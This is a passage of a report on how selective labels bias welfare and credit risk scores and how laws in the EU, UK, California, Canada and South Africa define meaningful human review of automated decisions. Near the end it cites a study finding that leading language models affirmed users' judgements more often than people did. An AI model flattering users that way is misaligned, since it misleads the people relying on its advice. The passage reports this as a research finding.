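The correction weights each investigated case to represent similar cases that the office did not investigate. Suppose an office investigates 50 of 100 high-scoring applications and finds 20 violations, and investigates 45 of 900 low-scoring ones and finds 2. The raw violation rate is 23% (22 / 95). But each high-scoring case had a 1 in 2 chance of selection, so it represents 2 applications, while each low-scoring case had a 1 in 20 chance and represents 20.

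estimated violations = 20 × 2 + 2 × 20 = 80

The estimated rate for the 1,000 applications is therefore 8%. Ensign and colleagues use the same idea to correct their urn model. If police go to a district 90% of the time, the department discards 90% of the crimes they discover there. In the simulations, the urn then appears to settle on the true proportions.

Weighting works only if the office knows each person's chance of selection and nobody's chance is zero. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the second condition often fails, for instance when some defendants are not eligible for bail. No weight can make up for people who never appear in the data. When officials choose the cases, the office has to estimate the chances from its records, and unrecorded reasons for suspicion make those estimates wrong. Large weights also magnify errors.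 In the example, a single mistaken verdict on a low-scoring applicant would move the estimate by two percentage points, and the office can reduce that risk only by investigating more people who are probably innocent.

Recent methods do more to account for what the data cannot show. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact estimates of accuracy and fairness only if selection was unrelated to the outcome among people with the same records. Without that assumption, it gives ranges for some measures. Valdrighi and colleagues build a range into the training. For each rejected applicant, the lender states the lowest and highest plausible chance of repayment, and the model learns to limit the damage in the worst case. In simulated lending, this performed nearly as well as retraining with every label known. But if the lender sets the range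 too low for people it has always refused, it may go on refusing them.

### Comparing strict and lenient officials

Where random investigations are impossible, differences between officials can supply some of the missing data, as in the bail study of judges on a rota. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of 100 defendants and 6 of them commit misconduct, while a lenient judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants and 10 of them do. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would, the 20 extra releases led to 4 extra cases of misconduct, a rate of 20%.

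That figure describes the defendants on whom the judges disagree. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, work out the conditions for extending it to everyone with similar records. Besides a rota and differences in strictness, unrecorded facts that affect a defendant's risk must not also affect how much the judges differ. This condition fails if, for example, both judges detain anyone who makes a threat in court. Chen and colleagues consider the conditions for an exact answer too strong for many settings, and also derive ranges for when those conditions fail.

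The comparison requires no new investigations or releases, but it relies on an existing unfairness, because whether people in the same position go free or stay in jail depends on which judge is on duty. If a court made its judges more consistent, it would treat defendants more fairly but learn less from its records.

### Keeping the score out of the label

An office can leave a random group unscored to find out what would happen without a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues call this group a holdout set and use it to train the next version of the model. Their example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Women in the holdout set would get ordinary care without the score, so some who needed aspirin would probably miss it. The researchers argue that refusing to accept this harm can be worse, because an inaccurate update then harms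 every later patient. They assume that risks drift over time and that the score helps. They also show that the holdout set can make up a smaller share of the population as it grows, because with a well-chosen size the total harm rises only in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the number of people, so eight times as many patients would mean about four times the harm.

An office may not need a permanent group. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a test that uses a limited number of cases to detect whether predictions change the outcomes they predict. An office could repeat this test periodically.

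For some people, no design can recover the outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of neurological recovery where treatment decisions leave some outcomes unknown. It evaluates a model on known outcomes where they exist and otherwise on experts' judgements of what would have happened. This exposes errors that a test on known outcomes alone would miss, but it assumes that the experts were not too pessimistic.

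The easiest measure is to record how each label came about, including whether the case came from a score, a tip or a random check, and whether the official saw the score before deciding. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends similar documentation in medicine, including who generated the labels and which ones carry a high risk of bias. Lighthouse Reports could not tell which of Rotterdam's training cases came from random checks, so it could not have tested the model on those alone even if the city had released the verdicts.

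Marking a label does not make it independent of the score. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a way to collect independent labels when checking conversations between customers and AI agents. A language model and a human reviewer label each sampled conversation separately, and a more senior reviewer sees both labels only if they differ. This takes staff time but places no burden on the customer. Its weakness is that if the model and the first reviewer make the same error, it becomes the final label without further review.

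## What the law counts as human involvement

A record of whether an official saw the score before deciding can also serve as legal evidence, because in several countries an applicant's rights depend on whether a person took a real part in the decision. The applicant may have a right to an explanation or a human review if software decided alone, but some of those rights no longer apply if an official took part. This gives agencies a reason to include a person who adds nothing to the decision, so regulators and courts have had to decide how much that person must do for their involvement to count.

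### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation relying on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

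*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), from the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, quotes European data protection authorities' guidelines on what counts as human involvement. Under these guidelines, an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and a person's oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Otherwise, the word "solely" would let organisations avoid the article by having an employee click a button. In its guidance on the British version of Article 22, the ICO explained that a decision can still be solely automated if a person enters the data and software then makes the decision. The clerk who ticked "documents late" on Brandt's record was therefore not legally involved in the decision, even though the tick may have raised Brandt's score.

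The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this standard to Uber in April 2023, after the company had closed several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber argued that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court held that Uber had not shown that the employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. An agency in the same position would need evidence of what its reviewers did.

### The SCHUFA judgment

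The leading case on Article 22 is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA predicts whether people will repay their debts by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her.

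OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score, which was 85.96% according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), and a broad outline of its method. It refused to reveal which facts it had used and how much each counted, calling these trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected OQ's complaint, and she went to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU court how to interpret Article 22.

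The EU court worked through three conditions.

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but the court read it broadly enough to include a calculated probability that somebody will pay.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score by itself.
3. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refuses a loan "in almost all cases" if the score is too low. Because the lender "draws strongly" on the score, the score itself significantly affects the applicant.

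SCHUFA's score was therefore an automated decision, which Article 22 prohibits unless one of the exceptions applies. Having a loan officer sign every refusal would not change that, because the Court of Justice treated the calculation of the score as the decision. The Wiesbaden court still had to determine whether German law authorised the scoring.

The EU court also wanted to close a gap in the right of people affected by an automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to disclose the information it held, and the lender might have to provide information it lacked, so OQ could have asked both without getting an explanation.

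### Public systems that only classify

The judgment concerned a private company, but Article 22 also binds public bodies. Verfassungsblog predicts that the ruling will affect every situation where one organisation, private or public, uses another's score or profile. Dutch debt collectors acted on the tax administration's "1x1" mark, but the ruling would apply there only if software had set the mark. A classification that an official assigns by hand is not an automated decision, even if the next office applies it mechanically.

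Brandt's housing office both calculates the score and acts on it. The argument about a gap is weaker here, because the office has all the information and cannot refer her to anybody else. The argument about influence still applies. If caseworkers approve 128 of 135 recommended holds, a flag leads to a hold 95% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from "almost all cases". But the court gave no percentage, and its reasoning about circumvention was specifically about situations with three parties.

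Poland's constitutional court treated a jobseeker's profile as a step towards a later decision, but the EU court has since rejected a similar argument that a score is only a "preparatory act".

"Draws strongly" is a crude test of human review, because careful and passive officials may follow the software equally often. The test makes sense for protecting the affected person's interest in an explanation, which is the same either way. Verfassungsblog also raises a practical problem. The same score may be a decision when one bank relies on it alone but not when another treats it as one factor among many, yet the agency has to inform people before it knows how its clients will use the score.

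A public body whose score is found to be a decision can often keep using the system if a law authorises it. Under SCHUFA, such a law must provide for sound statistical methods, measures against errors and discrimination, and at least the right to human intervention, to be heard and to challenge the result. A city could then let software hold payments, provided that Brandt could ask for a person to review the hold afterwards. If she knew about this right and the reviewer had time to consider her case properly, she would probably be better off than if a caseworker had approved the hold in advance without reading her file.

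In February 2025 the EU court explained in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* what "meaningful information" requires. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

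The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states' negotiators restored that structure in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus): Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026). They also clarified that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. A lender could then rely on the contract exception without proving that loan officers could not have made the decision.

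These amendments have not yet been adopted. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* explained that talks between the institutions could begin only once the European Parliament had settled its own position. In December 2026 the Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament had paused its negotiations because its largest political group was divided.

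### What a Dutch reviewer should be able to do

In March 2025, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens opened a consultation on a set of practical questions about what makes human involvement "meaningful". It groups the questions under the person, the technology, the process and the organisation's governance, and stresses that they are not a checklist.

Most importantly, reviewers should consider all the relevant facts, including ones the software never processed. If they have no room to do so, the decision may still count as solely automated. In the regulator's examples, a misplaced comma makes a normal amount look like fraud, an address field is empty because the person has a protected address, and a warehouse worker clocked in late because of a visit to the dentist. A person would quickly recognise each of these if the explanation were available, as with the double entry in Brandt's wages.

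Reviewers also need to be free from pressure to reach a particular result. In another example, a firm that assesses insurance claims tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. The reviewers may have the whole file and formal authority to reject the software's answer, but the instruction limits their judgement.

A third difficulty is that software gives exact numbers and people often cannot. An interviewer may sense that a candidate lacks leadership skills, then doubt it because an algorithm has scored the candidate's cover letter 9. An office that accepts only measurable reasons for an override would make such doubts worse. Not every hunch should override the software, though. The regulator also warns that reviewers have biases, may misjudge facts that software handles well, and can burden people with requests for more information.

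The remaining criteria include workload, timing, training and the order in which a reviewer sees the data. Brandt's caseworker had authority to reject the hold but saw only her class and had about eleven minutes per file. By these criteria, the approval would be weak evidence of human involvement. The document also warns designers not to focus so much on the reviewer that they forget to ask whether the decision itself is ethical.

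### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates a system from its design onwards, whether or not a person makes the final decision. Its strictest general duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many that authorities use to assess public benefit claims. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task, but not those that profile people. The developer of a model that scores benefit applicants therefore cannot avoid the rules by leaving the decision to an official.

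Article 10 requires providers, the organisations that develop a system or have it developed, to manage how they collect, label and clean data, and where it comes from. They must state their assumptions about what the data measure, which matters when the data are a proxy for something else. They must also examine the data for bias, especially where a system's results influence its future inputs. The data must be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Rotterdam would have struggled to show that its training set was representative enough, because it included so few people under 27.

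Article 10 does not specify how many annotators a provider needs, how it should treat their disagreements or whether it should publish individual votes. A provider could thoroughly document a majority vote among three people and still train its system on their shared prejudice.

Article 14 covers the system while it is in use. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens quotes its aim as to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". Providers must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the results, and disregard or reverse them. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties make it possible to override the system but do not require a caseworker to examine every file before approving it.

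The Act's definition of AI also excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, which leaves out much of the simpler software that has caused problems in government. Poland's points table might therefore fall outside the Act, although a similar system could still produce an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the EU postponed them through a separate omnibus on AI. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that Parliament and the member states failed to agree in April but reached a deal in May. EUbusiness's *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave final approval in June. The amendment took effect in July.

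Articles 10 and 14 now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as benefits, employment and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. IAPP's *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* shows that both dates were in the member states' draft from March. Systems already in use may have longer, since the original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

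### Britain's new test and an old duty

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the new version, in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling.

The new rules remove the general prohibition, except for decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. An organisation may automate other significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. For most decisions, British law therefore now guarantees human involvement after the decision instead of before it. A minister can also specify by regulation whether certain kinds of case involve a person meaningfully,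 so the test could change without a new act of parliament.

The ICO's established guidance on AI, written for the old Article 22, gives some idea of what "meaningful" requires. Reviewers should weigh and interpret a recommendation, look at all the available input data and consider other relevant factors. They also need the authority and competence to reject the recommendation.

This test is hard to apply to tools that summarise files. They make no decision, but a caseworker who reads only the summary has not looked at all the data. The Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) examines two Home Office tools, one that summarises asylum interviews and one that searches policy documents. It considers data protection alongside human rights, equality and the general rules on how officials must decide.

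Those general rules may demand more of an official than data protection law does. In 1976 a newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, dropped a plan to end selection in its secondary schools. The education secretary called this unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out the plan, but the courts sided with the council. The case, reported in 1977, is the source of the rule that decision-makers must ask themselves the right question and take reasonable steps to obtain the information they need to answer it.

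*AI in local decision making*, an article by the law firm Browne Jacobson, applies this duty to councils that rely on AI. A council may struggle to defend its decision if it cannot explain the source, relevance and quality of the key inputs. The argument is attractive because the duty applies to decisions that people make, which Article 22 usually doesn't cover. A British caseworker who held Brandt's money because of the words "high risk", without reading the payslip in the file, would find it hard to show that the inquiry was reasonable.

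Tameside is still a limited safeguard. Courts generally let the authority decide how much to investigate and intervene only if its choice was unreasonable, and a backlog of files could help to justify a short inquiry. An applicant also has to go to court, which few people will do over seven weeks of rent subsidy. The duty may be stricter where the consequences are more serious. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) discusses a recent case suggesting that the Home Secretary must inquire more thoroughly before some decisions to detain migrants.

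More specific rules may follow. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms to parliament, has taken on a project about automated decisions in the public sector, according to Local Government Lawyer.

### California and Canada

California has a more exact definition of human involvement than either Britain or the EU. Under regulations that took effect in January 2026, a reviewer must

- know how to interpret the software's output and use it to make the decision,
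- review and analyse that output together with any other relevant information, and
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The software counts as replacing human decision-making unless the reviewer meets all three requirements. From 1 January 2027, a business using such software for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing, must notify people and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Cigna's doctors had the authority to reject a denial, but they could hardly have analysed other relevant information in the 1.2 seconds they spent on a claim.

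These rules apply to businesses, so they would cover many private landlords but not a city housing office. If a human reviewer meets the three requirements, the software falls outside the rules, however strongly it influences the result. An earlier draft also covered software whose output was a key factor in a human decision, a test closer to SCHUFA's "draws strongly", but the regulator removed that part.

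Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, last revised in June 2025, binds federal departments and covers systems that assist an official's judgement as well as those that replace it. A department fills in a questionnaire that places its system at one of four impact levels. Systems at the two lower levels may decide without direct human involvement, while a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels. Departments must test for bias, inform people and offer them a way to challenge a decision, whether or not an official signs off on it.

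This arrangement is better than applying those protections only when no person is involved, because it gives departments little reason to add a token reviewer. Its weak point is that departments fill in the questionnaire about their own systems, and the immigration department rated the effect of its visa triage on people's rights as "little to no impact". The directive is also an internal government policy, which is easier to change than a law and gives a refused applicant less to rely on in court.

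### South Africa's grant case

South Africa's High Court ruled on the Social Relief of Distress grant, for which software did almost all the vetting. The government introduced the grant in May 2020 for people with virtually no income. According to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), regulations from April 2022 limited applications to an online form and often treated the software's decision as final. The software checked applicants' bank accounts and government databases. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, although the system's errors may not explain the whole drop.

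The checks could treat any deposit as income, even a loan or money someone was holding for a relative. Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa (2026) argue in *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* that without human review the system cannot account for how people with informal livelihoods get by.

The Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants challenged the regulations. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of them unconstitutional, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. It also ordered the government to accept applications in person, increase the grant over time and raise the income limit in line with the cost of living.

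The court's approach differs from Article 22 because the court examined whether the whole process excluded people entitled to the money. A caseworker who applied the same rule about deposits would have refused the same people, much as Michigan's investigators repeated the mistake about averaged wages. South African officials may still use automated checks, but the checks must respect the constitutional rights to equality and social security.

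The claimants' figures also cast doubt on appeals as a remedy. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports their argument that the databases wrongly excluded people 33% of the time and that 99% of appeals failed. If a third of refusals were wrong and the appealed cases were typical, a careful appeals body would have reversed about a third of the refusals it reviewed.

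The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that the Treasury put the cost of expanding the grant at up to 139 billion rand a year. One judge questioned whether people who cannot afford a phone should have to apply online. Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, reports that the court had not given judgment by 25 November. About 8 million people were receiving the grant then.

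### The steps that remain unregulated

The table compares what these rules require at each human step. It leaves out general duties, such as the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate.

| Rules | Human steps they address | Human steps they leave largely open |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with SCHUFA | Review of an automated decision, or of a score that largely determines one | Labelling, and classes that officials assign by hand |
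| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 14 | Data collection, labelling and the ability to override | Who the annotators are, and how closely a caseworker reads a file |
| UK data protection rules | Involvement in the decision, and review on request | Labelling, and most earlier steps once a person is meaningfully involved |
| Tameside duty | The official's inquiry before deciding | Design choices that no claimant brings before a court |
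| California's regulations | The reviewer's knowledge, analysis and authority | Everything in public offices, and earlier steps if the reviewer qualifies |
| Canada's directive | Impact assessment, bias testing and the final decision in high-impact cases | Provincial and city systems, and how closely the official looks |

Brandt could use the GDPR's general rules to have the double entry in her own tax record corrected. She has no similar right to correct the old verdicts on other households, even though a model trained on them produced her score.

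The cut-off receives the least attention. Officials may have to document it as part of a system's design, but none of the rules in the table requires the manager to justify how many wrong holds are acceptable for each household found to have undeclared income. The manager's cut-off of 0.15 put 95 honest households under suspicion in one month, and the office could comply with every rule about the caseworker's review without anyone asking why the cut-off was not 0.30.

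## Making human involvement effective and assigning responsibility

Most of these rules assume that a caseworker with enough time, training and authority will catch the system's mistakes. Green argues that this assumption is mostly false, and that policies relying on it do harm by making flawed systems look safe.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green sorts 41 policy documents by what they ask of people. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, but an agency can avoid the restriction by adding a token reviewer. Fourteen rely on officials' discretion to override the software, although the research Green surveys suggests that people usually override it in the wrong cases. The other seven ask for "meaningful" human input, but none defines it precisely.

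Agencies adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. In a 1983 paper on automatic control systems, Lisanne Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task".

Green also objects that the promise of a human check makes people accept systems they would otherwise reject. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, but let judges use it in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that is not allowed to change any is useless. If the court did not trust COMPAS, it should have demanded a better tool or kept COMPAS out of sentencing.

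A human check also gives an agency somebody to blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed its users, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, although the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigation was poor, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

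### Justifying the system before using it

Green's alternative is institutional oversight, which puts the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to explain in writing why it is suitable. Green would ban some uses outright, including facial recognition by police. For other uses, suitability would depend on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in open and rigorous tests.

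| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, using the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm makes most or all decisions | People decide, using the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

If the agency wants people and software to work together, it must also show that the combination works. Green suggests running experiments with members of the public, then with the officials who would use the system, and monitoring the system after launch. The agency would publish its evidence and could not start using the system until the public or an elected body approved. Green's model for cities is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments have needed council approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

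Brandt's housing office would have had to show that caseworkers could spot a wrong flag with only the words "high risk" on screen and eleven minutes per file. A test on a few dozen old files would probably have shown that they could not. The office could then have changed the screen before any applicant lost a payment.

### Replies to Green

Green's conclusion about human ability is too strong for cases in which the official can get facts that the software lacks, such as Brandt's payslip. The Colorado trial, published after Green's article, is the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to produce. In it, child-protection teams with a risk score seemed to prevent injuries. Its result weakens the claim that oversight rarely works, but strengthens the case for testing oversight first.

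A person may also deserve a human hearing even if it does not make decisions more accurate. Green agrees that individual justice needs human judgement where a decision involves ethics and context. But a hearing requires someone who listens and has to reply. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, under which an accountable person must explain their conduct to a forum that can question them, judge them and impose consequences. An appeal can give Brandt this kind of accountability, which a caseworker's click does not provide.

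Institutional oversight can fail as badly as individual review. In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change the algorithm. Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients could not stop Smart Check either. Even a binding vote might not protect welfare applicants, because a majority may approve harsh checks that it will never face.

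Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) propose giving applicants for and recipients of public benefits formal powers, at minimum the power to obtain information from the agency and its contractors, and paying them for their time. They wrote their report, *Rethinking the Loop*, for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group. They also warn that a standard 30-day comment period may be too short for a system that took years to develop.

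In *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) draws a more radical conclusion from the same weakness in human review. Himmelreich argues that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones and so ignore the software's advice when they need it most, and that decision-makers who know this should commit in advance to following the AI. Such a commitment could make sense for someone who has the same information as a well-tested system. At Brandt's office, however, it would mean that every wrong hold the model recommends takes effect.

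### The moral crumple zone

The Detroit detective became what Elish (2019) calls a "moral crumple zone". The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

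People in a crumple zone can be partly at fault. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. But Uber's software had also failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in Volvo safety features, including automatic braking, did not work while that software was driving. The local police chief suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault.

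Elish adds that crumple zones do not always form. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, investigators had spent months finding the cause, and the technicians could not have seen the fault. Welfare errors also tend to emerge slowly, so newspapers may blame the software or a minister. Blame is more likely to fall on Brandt's caseworker inside the office, when a supervisor asks who signed the hold.

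People can also shift blame onto software. Kentucky's judges released more people when a recommendation shielded them from blame, and many Polish clerks treated the computer as the real decision-maker. An office therefore needs to settle who is responsible for what before anything goes wrong. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on people working with robot swarms in emergencies, suggests a matrix that links the system's actions to engineers, operators, commanders and organisations. The table is a simple version for the housing office.

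| Person | Fair to blame for | Unfair to blame for |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Careless or dishonest labels | A guideline that counts honest mistakes as fraud |
| Data scientist | Hiding or failing to test for the model's weaknesses | A prediction target the department chose despite a warning |
| Manager | Setting a cut-off without considering wrong holds | A staff shortage the manager reported and the department ignored |
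| Caseworker | Ignoring a payslip that was on the screen, with time to read it | A double entry that the screen did not show |

*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) holds that a responsible person needs both freedom to decide and something to lose. People in a crumple zone have something to lose but no freedom to decide. The old investigators at Brandt's office are an extreme case, because they did not know that their verdicts would train a model. If the department head blamed a biased system on "bad labels", the investigators would be taking the blame for a use of their work they had never agreed to.

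The department head has the most discretion and so should be responsible for launching the system and for the conditions in which others work. Green would still hold caseworkers responsible, but would judge them by whether the office should have used the algorithm at all and whether anyone could reasonably have done the checking the office expected. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly argues that lawmakers should recognise that many failures are outside the reviewer's control.

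### Measures and their costs

Eight measures could make the people in the pipeline more effective. They are listed in the order in which they act on a case.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Sign that it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of labels and guidelines | The model learns a mistake that annotators share | A fresh panel changes fewer labels at each audit, with similar rates across groups | Experts' time, and new labels |
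| Public reasons for the cut-off | Nobody weighs wrong holds against missed cases | Wrong holds per household found stay within a published limit | Analysis and political argument |
| First judgement before the score | The class affects how the caseworker reads the file | More wrong recommendations corrected, without many more right ones overturned | A full reading of every file |
| Protected time | Caseworkers cannot look for evidence | Caseworkers correct more errors when they have fewer files | More staff |
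| Authority to override | Caseworkers approve results they doubt | Fewer recorded doubts end in approval without an inquiry | Supervisors' time, and less uniform decisions |
| Planted test errors | Attention fades when errors are rare | Caseworkers find more of the planted errors over time | Preparing the files, and possible resentment |
| Blind second decisions on a random sample | Wrong approvals stay hidden | Fewer wrong decisions in later samples | A second official for each sampled file |
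| Appeals that lead to corrections upstream | The same error harms the next applicant | Fewer appeals with the same cause | Staff with the power to change the system |

There is little evidence for most of these techniques. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban acknowledge that existing research does not establish which techniques work in benefits offices or what training staff need. They also expect the cost of oversight to offset some of the savings that lead agencies to buy the software. An office should include that cost when it decides whether to buy the system.

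### Before a case arrives

An audit of labels would give a sample of old cases to a new panel that has not seen the original verdicts. At the housing office, the panel should also question the guideline, for example by asking whether "undeclared income" includes an employer's mistake. Experiments have shown that the wording of a question can change annotators' labels, which is a good reason to audit the labels. No trial appears to have tested whether such audits improve decisions in welfare offices.

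There is no such evidence for publishing the reasons for a cut-off either, but the practice is worth trying because it takes little work and exposes a choice that office staff can otherwise make without noticing. The manager would have to write that the office accepts 95 wrong holds a month to find 40 households with undeclared income, and explain why. To avoid helping cheats, the office can publish its error figures and reasons without revealing which inputs raise a score.

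People also need opportunities to reject public reasons. The EDPS describes six principles from the legal scholar Johann Laux, who assumes that overseers may be biased or mistaken. The principles include written justification, limited terms for auditors, decisions by more than one person and a right to go to court. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban propose that agencies report regularly on a system's benefits and harms, so that the decision to keep using it is reconsidered.

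### At the caseworker's desk

Of the eight measures, asking for a judgement before showing the score has the most direct experimental support. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite an experiment by Agudo and colleagues, in which an algorithm's wrong advice influenced people less if they had already made their own judgement. But judging first can make people reject good advice too, so an office should try both orders.

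Most of the evidence on review time comes from failures. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent out debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the EDPS reports that many did not check them properly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy. Such cases show that too little time can make review worthless, but not how much time is enough.

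Longer reviews may take less extra staff time than managers fear. Spending 45 minutes instead of 11 on each of the 135 applications flagged in a month would take about 101 hours instead of 25, so the office would need roughly half an extra full-time post. If it cannot find the staff, it could follow Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban's suggestion and presume in the applicant's favour whenever a lack of oversight would delay a decision.

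Caseworkers also need to know that they may use the time to disagree. In some Polish job centres, managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend stating whether staff can replace the software's result entirely or only adjust it within a margin. The Polish interviews are good evidence that pressure from managers suppresses overrides, but nobody seems to have tested whether removing that pressure leads to better overrides.

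Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that focusing on one official and one screen overlooks caseworkers' relationships with colleagues, developers and the people affected. On this relational account, good oversight depends on those relationships because expertise comes from working with other people. A precise-looking score may discourage a caseworker from asking a colleague for advice. Chatbots could make this worse. In a study Banks cites, leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did.

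Banks proposes a theory without testing it, but the theory fits several known failures. The Dutch debt collectors who misread the "1x1" box had no obvious colleague to ask, and Rotterdam's caseworkers did not know what developers had done with their comments. The theory also fits the child-protection trial in which the tool reduced inequality more when larger teams used it. A weekly hour in which caseworkers, a data scientist and an appeals officer discuss a few difficult files would be an inexpensive way to test the idea.

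### Testing the reviewers

Discussion may improve decisions but makes it harder to measure what each reviewer would have noticed alone. The EDPS describes two forms of the "four-eyes principle", under which two people check a decision. In the sequential form, the second person sees the first decision and confirms or challenges it. In the parallel form, neither knows what the other decided. An office that wants to measure errors needs the parallel form, at least for a random sample.

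Michigan's re-examination of old fraud findings is strong evidence that deciding cases a second time can reveal mistakes, but not that it makes the original reviewers better. The EDPS warns that reviewing a sample comes too late for people already harmed, and that applicants outside the sample may never learn of an error. The office therefore has to correct the cause of each mistake it finds and check other files for the same problem.

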